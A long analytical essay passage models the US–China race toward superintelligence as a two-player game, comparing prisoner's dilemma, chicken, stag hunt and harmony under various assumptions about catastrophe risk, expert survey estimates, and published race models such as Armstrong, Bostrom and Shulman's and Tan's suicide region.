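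The second racer also matters less if the first superintelligence ends the race. Roussel and colleagues assume that it does, so in their model the danger depends only on how careful the winner was. They put the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent if the winner raced and at zero if it paused. A second racer therefore adds danger only by removing the chance that a state that pauses will win. For two equally capable states, at the lower of their two levels of technological uncertainty, their formula gives a racer about an 82 per cent chance of beating a state that pauses. The risk of catastrophe is then about 12 per cent with one racer and 15 per cent with two.

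### How much worse two racers must be

The RAND model cannot represent this disagreement, because its cost c is the same whether one state races or both do. The calculation below, which is not from Abraham and colleagues, extends the model by letting the two costs differ. Let c1 be the expected cost of catastrophe when one state races, and c2 the expected cost when both do. Each is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would cause.

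In the earlier invented example, racing improved a state's chance of finishing first by an amount worth 20, whatever its rival did. If the rival holds back, a state that races creates the cost c1, which would otherwise be zero. If the rival is already racing, the state faces c1 anyway, and joining in raises it to c2. So:

greed = 20 − c1

fear = 20 − (c2 − c1)

Different pairs of costs produce all four of these games:

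| c1 | c2 | Greed | Fear | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | −10 | Chicken |
| 30 | 40 | −10 | 10 | Stag hunt |
| 30 | 60 | −10 | −10 | Harmony |

For the game to be chicken, c1 has to be less than 20, so that racing alone is worthwhile, and c2 − c1 has to be more than 20, so that joining a race is not. The second racer must therefore add more to the expected cost than the first did, which means that c2 must be more than twice c1. That alone is not enough, however. If c1 were 2 and c2 were 10, the second racer would add only 8, and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

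If each racer has an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 2p − p², which is always less than 2p. If each risk is 10 per cent, the total is 19 per cent. When the harm is the same in every case, c2 is less than twice c1, so the game can never be chicken. This result assumes that racing is worth 20 whether or not the rival races. If it is worth less against a rival that races, independent risks can produce chicken.

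Otherwise, each racer has to make the other slightly more dangerous. If a mutual race raises each state's risk from 10 to 11 per cent, the total is about 21 per cent, which is more than double the lone-race risk. If it raises each to 15 per cent, the total is about 28 per cent. With a harm of 150, c1 is 15 and c2 is about 42 in that case. Greed is 5 and fear is about −7, so the game is chicken. The loss of time for safety matters most here, because it could make both states more careless at once. A catastrophe that needs two racers, such as a war that begins in a crisis between them, has a c1 of almost zero, so it easily passes the doubling test.

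On these assumptions, someone who thinks a single racer would probably destroy the world cannot be playing chicken. If the lone-race risk is above one half, the mutual-race risk can't be twice as large, because no probability exceeds one. When the harm is also very large compared with the value of winning, greed is negative. The game is then a stag hunt if the second racer adds less than 20 to the expected cost, and harmony if it adds more.

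## How likely misalignment must be to change the game

Each of the costs c1 and c2 in the last example was a probability multiplied by a harm. Separating the two shows how likely a catastrophe has to be before a government changes its mind about racing. Let K be the harm from an AI catastrophe, in the same units as the other payoffs, and let p1 and p2 be the lone-race risk and the mutual-race risk. Racing still improves a state's chance of finishing first by an amount worth 20. So:

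greed = 20 − K × p1

fear = 20 − K × (p2 − p1)

Suppose K is 400, which is five times the gap between coming first and second in the earlier example. Greed is then zero when p1 is 5 per cent, because 5 per cent of 400 is 20. Fear is zero when p2 is 5 percentage points higher than p1. These two boundaries divide the possible pairs of risks into four regions.

| | p2 is less than 5 points above p1 | p2 is more than 5 points above p1 |
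|---|---|---|
| p1 below 5 per cent | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| p1 above 5 per cent | Stag hunt | Harmony |

The choice of K matters as much as the probabilities. The threshold is 20 divided by K, so it is 20 per cent when K is 100 and 1 per cent when K is 2,000. A government that thought extinction a hundred times as bad as coming second instead of first would have a K of 8,000, and would stop wanting to race alone once p1 passed 0.25 per cent.

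The formulas also assume that nothing goes wrong if both states hold back. If some danger remains even then, greed depends on how much more danger a lone racer adds.

A government might learn, as AI systems become more capable, that they are harder to control than it had thought. It might still believe, as it did before, that two racers are three times as dangerous as one, perhaps because neither has time for safety work while the other is racing.

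| p1 | p2 | Greed | Fear | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 16 | 12 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3% | 9% | 8 | −4 | Chicken |
| 6% | 18% | −4 | −28 | Harmony |

The game becomes chicken when p1 reaches 2.5 per cent and harmony when it reaches 5 per cent. Between those values the government would still race against a restrained rival but would give way to a racing one. This band is so narrow that a government would skip it if an accident raised its estimate from 2 to 6 per cent. If the government thought two racers were only one and a half times as dangerous as one, the game would never become chicken, but would be a stag hunt while p1 was between 5 and 10 per cent, then harmony. If two racers were exactly twice as dangerous, the game would change directly from a prisoner's dilemma to harmony.

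### The threshold in the LessWrong model

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the LessWrong essay from August 2026, derives a threshold from a model in which catastrophe also destroys the prize. W is the value of winning the race with an AI that stays under control, L is the value of losing to a rival whose AI stays under control, and D is the value of doom, in which the winner loses control. L and D are negative. The probability of doom if anybody builds the AI is q.

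If nobody builds, nothing happens, so R is zero. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The essay also assumes that losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, so that W and L cancel out when the chances are even. The payoffs are:

T = (1 − q)W + qD

R = 0

P = qD

S = −(1 − q)W + qD

Since R is zero, greed is just T. Writing |D| for the size of the loss from doom, greed is positive when (1 − q)W is greater than q|D|. Rearranging this gives

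q < W / (W + |D|).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold (as long as q is above zero) and a stag hunt above it. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. The threshold reaches 50 per cent only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

Fear is P minus S, and the doom term qD appears in both, so it cancels. This leaves (1 − q)W, which is positive unless doom is certain. Like the RAND model, this model therefore cannot produce chicken, because a second builder adds no danger. The essay assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent its creation, so only the winner's mistakes matter. This assumption keeps the state on the line where p1 equals p2 on the map above.

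The game can become Chicken if the probability of doom differs between one builder (q1) and two (q2). Fear is then (1 − q1)W − (q2 − q1)|D|. If W is 10, D is −90 and q1 is 5 per cent, the state still wants to build alone, but if q2 is above about 15.6 per cent, it prefers to give way to a rival that builds. As in the extended RAND model, the second racer has to more than double the danger for the game to be Chicken.

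*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* was partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that states can possess nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. In his view, a country that kept its promise not to build one could not retaliate if its rival built one in secret. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 per cent. The essay answers that even the use of nuclear weapons is a stag hunt if a first strike can weaken retaliation without preventing it. In its example, a country gets zero if neither side strikes and −2 if it strikes a rival that holds fire. If the rival is going to strike, the country gets −4 by striking too and −5 by waiting.

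Ash is right that the value of losing matters, but it doesn't affect the threshold, because neither T nor R includes a loss to the rival. It affects how much risk a state can accept that its rival will build. Take W as 10, L as −10, D as −90 and q as 20 per cent. Greed is then −10 and fear is 8, so the state should hold back if it puts the chance that its rival will build below about 56 per cent. If losing is five times as bad, with L at −50, fear rises to 24, and the state should hold back only if that chance is below about 29 per cent. The game is a stag hunt in both cases, but a treaty would need much better verification in the second.

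### Disputes over the value of winning and doom

The essay treats a ratio of 9 to 1 as conservative, since doom means a complete loss of human control and probably extinction. One commenter objected that winning might be at least as good as doom is bad, because the winner could use the resources of the reachable universe for its own values. The commenter first thought this irrelevant, since politicians do not reason like utilitarians, who add up the welfare of everyone affected. But an individual leader might compare dying of old age with living almost indefinitely, which could make winning very attractive even to someone with no interest in distant galaxies. The essay's author replied that most government officials do not take life extension into account, although the heads of AI companies might. The commenter expected leaders to start thinking about it at about the same time as they started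 thinking about extinction.

The same commenter suggested that losing might not be so bad, because a winning rival would be unlikely to wipe out the other side and would share many of its values. This changes the game when q is low. Suppose W is 10 and D is −90, as before, but L is only −5. An even chance of winning or losing is then worth 2.5, and both states prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint as long as q is below about 2.7 per cent. The game is deadlock below 2.7 per cent, a prisoner's dilemma between 2.7 and 10 per cent, and a stag hunt above 10 per cent.

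Another commenter proposed a game in which every outcome has an enormous negative payoff unless both sides refrain. The model gives this game when q is 1, and holding back is then never worse than building. The essay's author added that harmony would cover a much wider range if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause doom. Suppose each of two systems fails independently with probability q and either failure is fatal. With W at 10 and D at −90, the game is a stag hunt only when q is between 10 and about 11 per cent, and harmony above that. It is still never chicken, because adding a second system slightly less than doubles the risk of doom.

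### What experts estimate

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, collected answers for its latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied. Asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, researchers gave a median answer of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question combined, 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

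The median in 2023 was 5 per cent, so it doubled in about a year. Opinion may have changed less than that suggests. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 mean as 16.2 per cent, only about two points lower, and people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10. The sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew it from. The answers are also nearly two years old.

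Wording can change survey answers a great deal, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns in a review of forecasting methods. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the automation of every occupation at 2098. Answers to the risk question seem less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that of four versions asked in 2023, three had a median answer of 5 per cent and one had 10 per cent.

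Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience of a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a similar question before the event. However, the audience had chosen to attend, and the question added a qualification about "unimpeded" development. By contrast, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them, and concludes that existential threat was not a general concern. The two surveys may not conflict, since a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent might still name something else when asked about worries.

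Among the heads of AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the risk at 10 to 25 per cent and Elon Musk of xAI at 10 to 30 per cent, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have criticised quoting such numbers. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Altman calling the risk "not zero" and Hassabis calling it "definitely non-zero" and probably "non-negligible".

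Several researchers estimated the risk of human extinction from AI in September 2026, after a former Anthropic researcher's public resignation drew attention to it. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He also said that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. In interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 per cent, and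 Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about half. Palisade admits that its sample is unrepresentative. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the risk at less than 0.01 per cent, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* synthesizes existing research with support from many governments. Its disclaimer says it does not necessarily represent their views, so readers cannot infer those governments' positions from it.

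### Why a survey answer is neither p1 nor p2

A researcher who says 10 per cent is averaging over many possible futures. In some, the United States and China race, in some only one does, and in others they sign a treaty. Someone who thinks racing would be very dangerous but expects a treaty might give the same answer as someone who expects a race and thinks it fairly safe.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that neither state will race, a 30 per cent chance that one will, and a 50 per cent chance that both will. If there is no risk when neither races, each pair of risks below gives an overall risk of exactly 10 per cent. The games are taken from the map with K at 400.

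| p1 | p2 | Overall answer | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17.6% | 10% | Chicken |
| 7% | 15.8% | 10% | Harmony |
| 12% | 12.8% | 10% | Stag hunt |

An answer of 10 per cent or more rules out a prisoner's dilemma on this map. In that game p1 is below 5 per cent and p2 is less than 5 points higher, so both, and therefore their average, are below 10 per cent. The 51 per cent of researchers who answered 10 per cent or more could not consistently call the race a prisoner's dilemma if they accepted a K of 400 and the other assumptions. The conclusion is weaker if part of the danger would remain even when both states held back, because racing would then account for only some of the 10 per cent. Governments also may not share the researchers' beliefs.

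A survey would be more useful for the model if it gave separate probabilities of catastrophe under mutual restraint, a lone race and a mutual race. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the closest match, a survey from May and June 2026. Experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe would kill more than 10 per cent of the world's people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid up to 2030.

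If slow progress stood for mutual restraint and rapid progress for a mutual race, racing by both states would add 8 percentage points. The game would then depend on how those points are split between the first state to race and the second. With K at 400, it is a prisoner's dilemma if each adds 4 points, chicken if the first adds 2 and the second 6, and a stag hunt if the first adds 6 and the second 2. Harmony is impossible because each state would have to add more than 5 points.

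This translation is rough. Progress could be rapid without a race between states if the technology turned out to be easy, and two states could race hard and still make slow progress. The forecasters also estimated how dangerous a world with rapid progress would be, which is not quite the same as how much danger a government would create by choosing to speed up. Killing a tenth of humanity is also far less bad than killing everyone, so K should be smaller than it is for extinction.

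Definitions of catastrophe vary even more widely between surveys. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody introduces more safeguards, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050, which the median expert thought 62 per cent likely. Using that 62 per cent in the model with a K meant for extinction would be a serious mistake.

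### If catastrophe is infinitely bad, or impossible

Someone who cares about every future generation might want K to be unlimited. As K grows, the threshold of 20 divided by K falls towards zero, so even a tiny lone-race risk can make greed negative. If K were about 6.7 million, or roughly 330,000 times the gain from racing, the threshold would be three in a million, which was Arthur Compton's limit for the risk of igniting the atmosphere. A lone-race risk of 0.01 per cent would then be more than thirty times the threshold.

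A larger K also makes chicken harder to reach. The state must want to race alone, so p1 has to be below a threshold that approaches zero as K grows, while p2 has to be higher. When K is very large, only a state that thinks racing alone is almost perfectly safe can be in chicken. A state might think this if, for example, the danger it fears is a war that could only happen with two racers.

If K is infinite and p1 is above zero, S and P are both minus infinity, so a state could not use them to choose between holding back alone and joining a race, even if the risk were 1 per cent in one case and 99 per cent in the other. If any danger remains under mutual restraint, all four payoffs are minus infinity. A very large finite K avoids this problem but does not answer the commenter's objection that the value of winning may also grow with the size of the future. In the LessWrong model, multiplying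 W and D by the same number does not change the threshold.

At the other extreme, a government might think that an AI catastrophe is impossible. The Los Angeles Times gives two reasons that optimists offer for low estimates: people usually fix new problems as they emerge, and even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. If p1 and p2 are both zero, greed and fear are both 20 and racing is the best reply whatever the rival does. But R and P are now equal, at 60 each in the earlier example, so the government gains nothing from mutual restraint and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. If waiting has any drawback, the game is deadlock. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma again if racing has other drawbacks, such as wasted money or a higher chance of war, that outweigh those of waiting.

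A government that thinks the risk is probably zero, but isn't certain, may still have reason not to race alone. Suppose it thinks two groups of advisers are equally likely to be right, and one puts the risk from racing alone at zero while the other puts it at 12 per cent. Its own estimate should then be 6 per cent, which is enough to make racing alone a bad choice when K is 400.

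## When each state chooses how much safety to give up for speed

The thresholds in the previous section treat p1 and p2 as fixed. In practice, both depend on how much testing and other safety work the racing states skip, and a state can skip a little or a lot. Several models therefore let each state pick a safety level between 0 and 100 per cent, instead of choosing only between racing and holding back. A higher level slows the state down, and the chance of catastrophe depends on the levels the states pick.

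When a rival cuts safety to move faster, a state might cut more of its own safety to keep up, as in a stag hunt. It might instead cut less, as in chicken, because two careless developers would be too dangerous.

### Two best-reply lines

In a game like the stag hunt, a state's best safety level rises with its rival's. For example, it might be 20 per cent plus 0.6 times the rival's level, which is 80 per cent against a fully careful rival and 20 per cent against a reckless one. In a game like chicken, the state's best level falls as its rival's rises. It might be 80 per cent minus 0.6 times the rival's level, which is 20 per cent against a fully careful rival and 80 per cent against a reckless one.

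If both states have the same line, they end up at 50 per cent in either game, so an observer could not tell from the safety levels alone which game they were playing. But if a new law raised one state's level to 60 per cent, the other would move up to 56 per cent in the first game and down to 44 per cent in the second. Steeper lines can produce several equilibria. A rising line that is steep in the middle can produce one careful equilibrium and one careless one, as in a stag hunt. A steep falling line can leave one state careful and the other careless, as in chicken.

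With only two options, the line rises if fear is greater than greed, because a state then gains more from racing when its rival races than when its rival holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma the line can rise or fall, since racing is always the better reply and only the size of the gain changes. In the extended RAND model, where c1 and c2 are the expected costs of catastrophe with one and two racers, fear minus greed is 2c1 − c2. The line therefore falls exactly when the second racer more than doubles the expected cost, which is the same condition that chicken requires in that model.

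### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster, worth 0 to every team. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 minus "enmity" if another team's does. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

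Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.6. If the leader took every precaution, the laggard could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below 0.7. That would be worth almost 0.7 to the laggard, compared with 0.4 for letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.5. The laggard would then have to cut its own to just below 0.2 to overtake, which is worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2).

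In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader would cut its safety to about 0.17. Its best-reply line rises one for one with the laggard's safety level, because its lead limits how much more careful than the laggard it can be.

The model draws each team's capability at random from between zero and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners, and the race is safer. When µ is close to zero, the teams abandon safety altogether. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

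| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. But more teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. With µ at 10 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

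A strong team that knows only its own capability has no reason to hurry. Once teams know everyone's capabilities, a strong team will also cut safety if another is close behind. This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins.

### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race in which a state that is behind can still win by luck. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead makes victory much more likely, and measure this with a number m. A lead of 0.2 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning when m is 5 and 88 per cent when m is 10.

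More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. When two states are evenly matched and know it, the payoff formula implies a safety level of 2 ÷ (m × enmity), up to 100 per cent. With enmity at 0.9, the states take every precaution if m is 2, but drop to 44 per cent safety if m is 5 and to 22 per cent if m is 10.

The same formula gives the slope of the best-reply line, which is

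1 − enmity × (1 − the state's chance of winning).

The slope is never negative, so a state cuts more safety when its rival does. With even odds and enmity at 0.9, it cuts about 5.5 points for every 10 its rival cuts. This is partly because a faster rival is more likely to win, and the state's own precautions matter only if it wins. A careless rival's victory would also probably end in disaster, so the state has more to gain by beating it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find this pattern between different kinds of government too. They assume that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, so a democracy chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

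Luck also changes the effect of information. When states know each other's capabilities, they relax if they are far apart and hurry if they are close. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, public information is therefore safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher. A state may also hurry because it wrongly thinks it is behind. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the United States learned otherwise in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that accurate Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race, but missile counts are little evidence of how many precautions either side skipped.

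In an extension of the model, the loser's tests can also go wrong. The chance of avoiding disaster is then a weighted average of both states' safety levels. The more weight the loser's safety level has, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

This extension also weakens the pressure to copy a careless rival, because the rival's carelessness now endangers the prize even if the state wins. When the winner and loser have equal weight, an evenly matched state's best level of safety does not depend on its rival's. A state that is likely to lose may do best to raise its safety when its rival cuts back. For example, at maximum enmity, a state with a 25 per cent chance of winning would raise its safety by about 5 points if its rival cut safety by 10.

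### When better safety techniques make a race more dangerous

In the models above, each state chooses its safety level once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, instead lets two states learn over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. States have a reason to wait because there is no danger at the highest level of knowledge, but a state that waits may lose to one that does not.

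Safer technology sometimes makes the race more dangerous, because a state that was afraid to use a powerful system becomes willing to. In one illustration, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a step ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states wait. Between 17 and 20 per cent, only the laggard waits, and below 17 per cent neither does. A safety technique that cut the risk from 18 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. A larger improvement would lower it, since the states can't become any more reckless once they are deploying their most powerful systems at every stage. For the same reason, small improvements are more likely to help between bitter enemies, who would use those systems anyway.

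Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A laggard with no real chance of winning gives up. But a laggard that hates to lose, and might still win with less advanced technology, deploys early, at the limit of what it understands. If it caught up, it could deploy an equally capable system while knowing more about how to control it. In their example, catching up lowers the risk from 11 to 1 per cent per attempt. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, catching up never makes a system safer, so a smaller lead only increases the pressure to cut corners.

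A reckless laggard may make the leader reckless too, because a leader that wins quickly ends the race before the laggard can cause a disaster. So the best-reply line tends to rise here too. In the middle range of incentives, states are willing to avoid the riskier versions if and only if they expect each other to, as in a stag hunt. The results above describe the safest equilibrium in each case, so states that distrust each other could end up in a less safe one.

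### The suicide region

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that states will race to deploy AGI even if they expect to end up worse off. In Tan's model, the chance π that AGI is aligned rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. At one possible learning rate, π would be 39 per cent after one year, 78 per cent after three and 92 per cent after five.

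The first state to deploy pays a cost I. If the AGI is aligned, the state wins a prize V, and if it is not, both states suffer a loss D. When the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are:

leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = −(1 − π)D

As in the RAND model, the shared loss cancels out, so leading is better than following whenever V is more than I ÷ π, however large D is. But leading is better than nobody deploying only if the leader's payoff is positive, which requires V to be more than (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. A state in this region expects to be worse off than if nobody deployed, but deploys to avoid being second.

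In an invented example where I is 10, D is 200 and π is 80 per cent, the suicide region runs from a V of 12.5 to 62.5. Doubling D to 400 leaves the lower boundary unchanged and raises the upper one to 112.5. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe widens the region in which states deploy against their own interest, and does not deter the race.

That conclusion depends on what each state expects its rival to do. Suppose V is 40, so the leader gets −18 and the follower −40, and suppose both states get zero if they both wait. If both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first and expects −29. Greed is then −18 and fear is 11, so the game is a stag hunt and mutual waiting is also an equilibrium. With D at 200, a state should try to deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 62 per cent likely to try. With D at 400, the threshold rises to 84 per cent. A worse catastrophe therefore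 encourages restraint if there is any real chance that the rival will wait. Tan answers that the model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate.

An even more important assumption is that a follower is in as much danger as a racer, which makes p1 and p2 equal. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state preserves the peace by refraining from striking, and has a stronger reason to refrain the more destructive a war would be.

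But suppose V is 40 and a leader with no rival in the race would use the extra time to raise π from 80 to 95 per cent. A state that races alone then gets 18 and one that holds back alone gets −10, while mutual waiting is still worth zero and a mutual race −29. This ranking is chicken, although V, D and I have not changed.

A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to be first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. If it believes its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 70 per cent chance, the premium is 10 per cent of D. In this case, a larger D does make the state more eager to race.

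Tan proposes two remedies. The first is a deposit that a state forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D, which Tan admits no state could pay if D meant global ruin. The second guarantees the follower a share of the prize. In the example with D at 200, a share of about 44 per cent would be enough to stop states from deploying before it was in their joint interest.

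### When unsafe racing is a social dilemma

Regulating a race makes sense only if the racers would be better off being careful together. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, use evolutionary game theory to find out when they would be. Players in a large population copy the strategies of those who are doing better, instead of calculating a best reply. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

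A player that skips safety moves faster, 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If the final prize is close and much larger than the profits along the way, two safe players earn 1 unit each per round. When one player is unsafe and the other safe, the unsafe player earns 3 if it avoids a setback and the safe player gets almost nothing. Two unsafe players each earn 1.5 if they avoid a setback. Which game the players face therefore depends on the chance of a setback.

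| Chance of a setback | Game | Behaviour that spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 33–67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 67–78% | Stag hunt | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt | Safe |

Han and colleagues call the range from 33 to 78 per cent the dilemma zone, because players would do better if all were safe but drift into unsafe behaviour. Below this range, safety rules would make the players poorer, and above it the players are careful without rules. The zone grows with the number of players. When the prize is far off, profits along the way matter more and safe behaviour usually spreads by itself, and can do so even when the players would gain more from taking risks.

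"Better off" refers only to the players. In the main model, a setback harms only the racer that suffers it, though Han and colleagues report that the results for a close prize are the same when all the racers share the harm. If a disaster would also kill bystanders, a 30 per cent chance of it would hardly justify leaving the race alone.

The game is never chicken, because a setback takes away a player's winnings but leaves it no worse off than a player that lost the race. This can change if a setback is worse than losing. If the chance of a setback were 10 per cent and each one took away an extra 15 units, racing alone would be worth 1.2, mutual safety 1, holding back alone about zero, and mutual racing −0.15. Each setback harms only the state that suffers it, and a state that holds back avoids it completely, like the driver who swerves.

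### How far p2 can rise above p1

If only the winner's precautions count and every racer takes the same risk, the risk when one state races alone (p1) is the racer's own risk multiplied by its chance of winning. The risk when both race (p2) is the racer's own risk. So p2 is at most twice p1 if a lone racer is at least as likely to win as its careful rival. But when states choose their safety levels, two racers may push each other into taking more risk than either would take alone.

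The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues shows how much this matters. With m at 5 and enmity at 0.9, two evenly matched states that race each settle at 44 per cent safety, while a state that holds back keeps full safety. The table, calculated here from their payoff formula, compares two assumptions about a state that races alone. It might cut its safety to 44 per cent regardless of what its rival does, or it might choose its best level after seeing its rival commit to full safety.

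| | Lone racer always cuts to 44% safety | Lone racer adjusts to its rival |
|---|---|---|
| T, races alone | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| R, both hold back | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| P, both race | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| S, holds back alone | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Lone-race risk (p1) | 52% | 14% |
| Mutual-race risk (p2) | 56% | 56% |
| Game | Stag hunt | Chicken |

A state that races alone and adjusts its safety level chooses about 81 per cent safety, because it can stay ahead of a careful rival without cutting much. If the other state joined the race, the danger would quadruple, so it does better to hold back. Evenly matched states rank the outcomes the same way at every combination of m and enmity at which they cut safety. The risks are not forecasts, since nobody has measured enmity or m for an AI race.

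A rising best-reply line can therefore lead to chicken when states first decide whether to race at all. Once both are racing, each state copies its rival's carelessness, so a visible commitment to safety makes the rival more careful. If the rival does not see or believe the commitment, it stays at 44 per cent, and the state that held back gets only 0.10.

A lone racer might also fail to slow down for reasons of its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

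## What winning is worth and what losing costs

A government might race because it wants the power that winning would bring, or because it dreads a rival having that power. Most of the models in the previous section combine these motives in one number, enmity, but the two motives change the ranking of outcomes differently. The prize of dominance raises greed more than fear, because a state that races alone is surer of winning than a state in a mutual race. Dread of a dominant rival raises fear, because it makes holding back alone look worse. It doesn't affect greed if the rival cannot win when the state races alone or when both hold back.

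The following example, calculated here with invented numbers, separates the two. Winning with an AI that stays under control is worth 10, doom is worth −100 and mutual restraint is worth zero. A lone racer always wins, and two racers have an even chance. Each racer independently has a probability p of causing doom. If L is the value of losing to a rival whose AI stays under control, the payoffs are:

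T = 10(1 − p) − 100p

R = 0

P = (1 − p)² × (10 + L) ÷ 2 − 100(2p − p²)

S = (1 − p)L − 100p

When p is 7 per cent, the cost of losing decides the game.

| p = 7% | Losing costs nothing (L = 0) | Losing costs 10 (L = −10) |
|---|---|---|
| T, races alone | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| R, both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| P, both race | −9.2 | −13.5 |
| S, holds back alone | −7.0 | −16.3 |
| Greed (T − R) | 2.3 | 2.3 |
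| Fear (P − S) | −2.2 | 2.8 |
| Game | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |

Other values of p give these games:

| Game | Losing costs nothing | Losing costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Below 2.4% | Never |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2.4–4.8% | 0–9.1% |
| Chicken | 4.8–9.1% | Never |
| Stag hunt | Never | 9.1–10% |
| Harmony | Above 9.1% | Above 10% |

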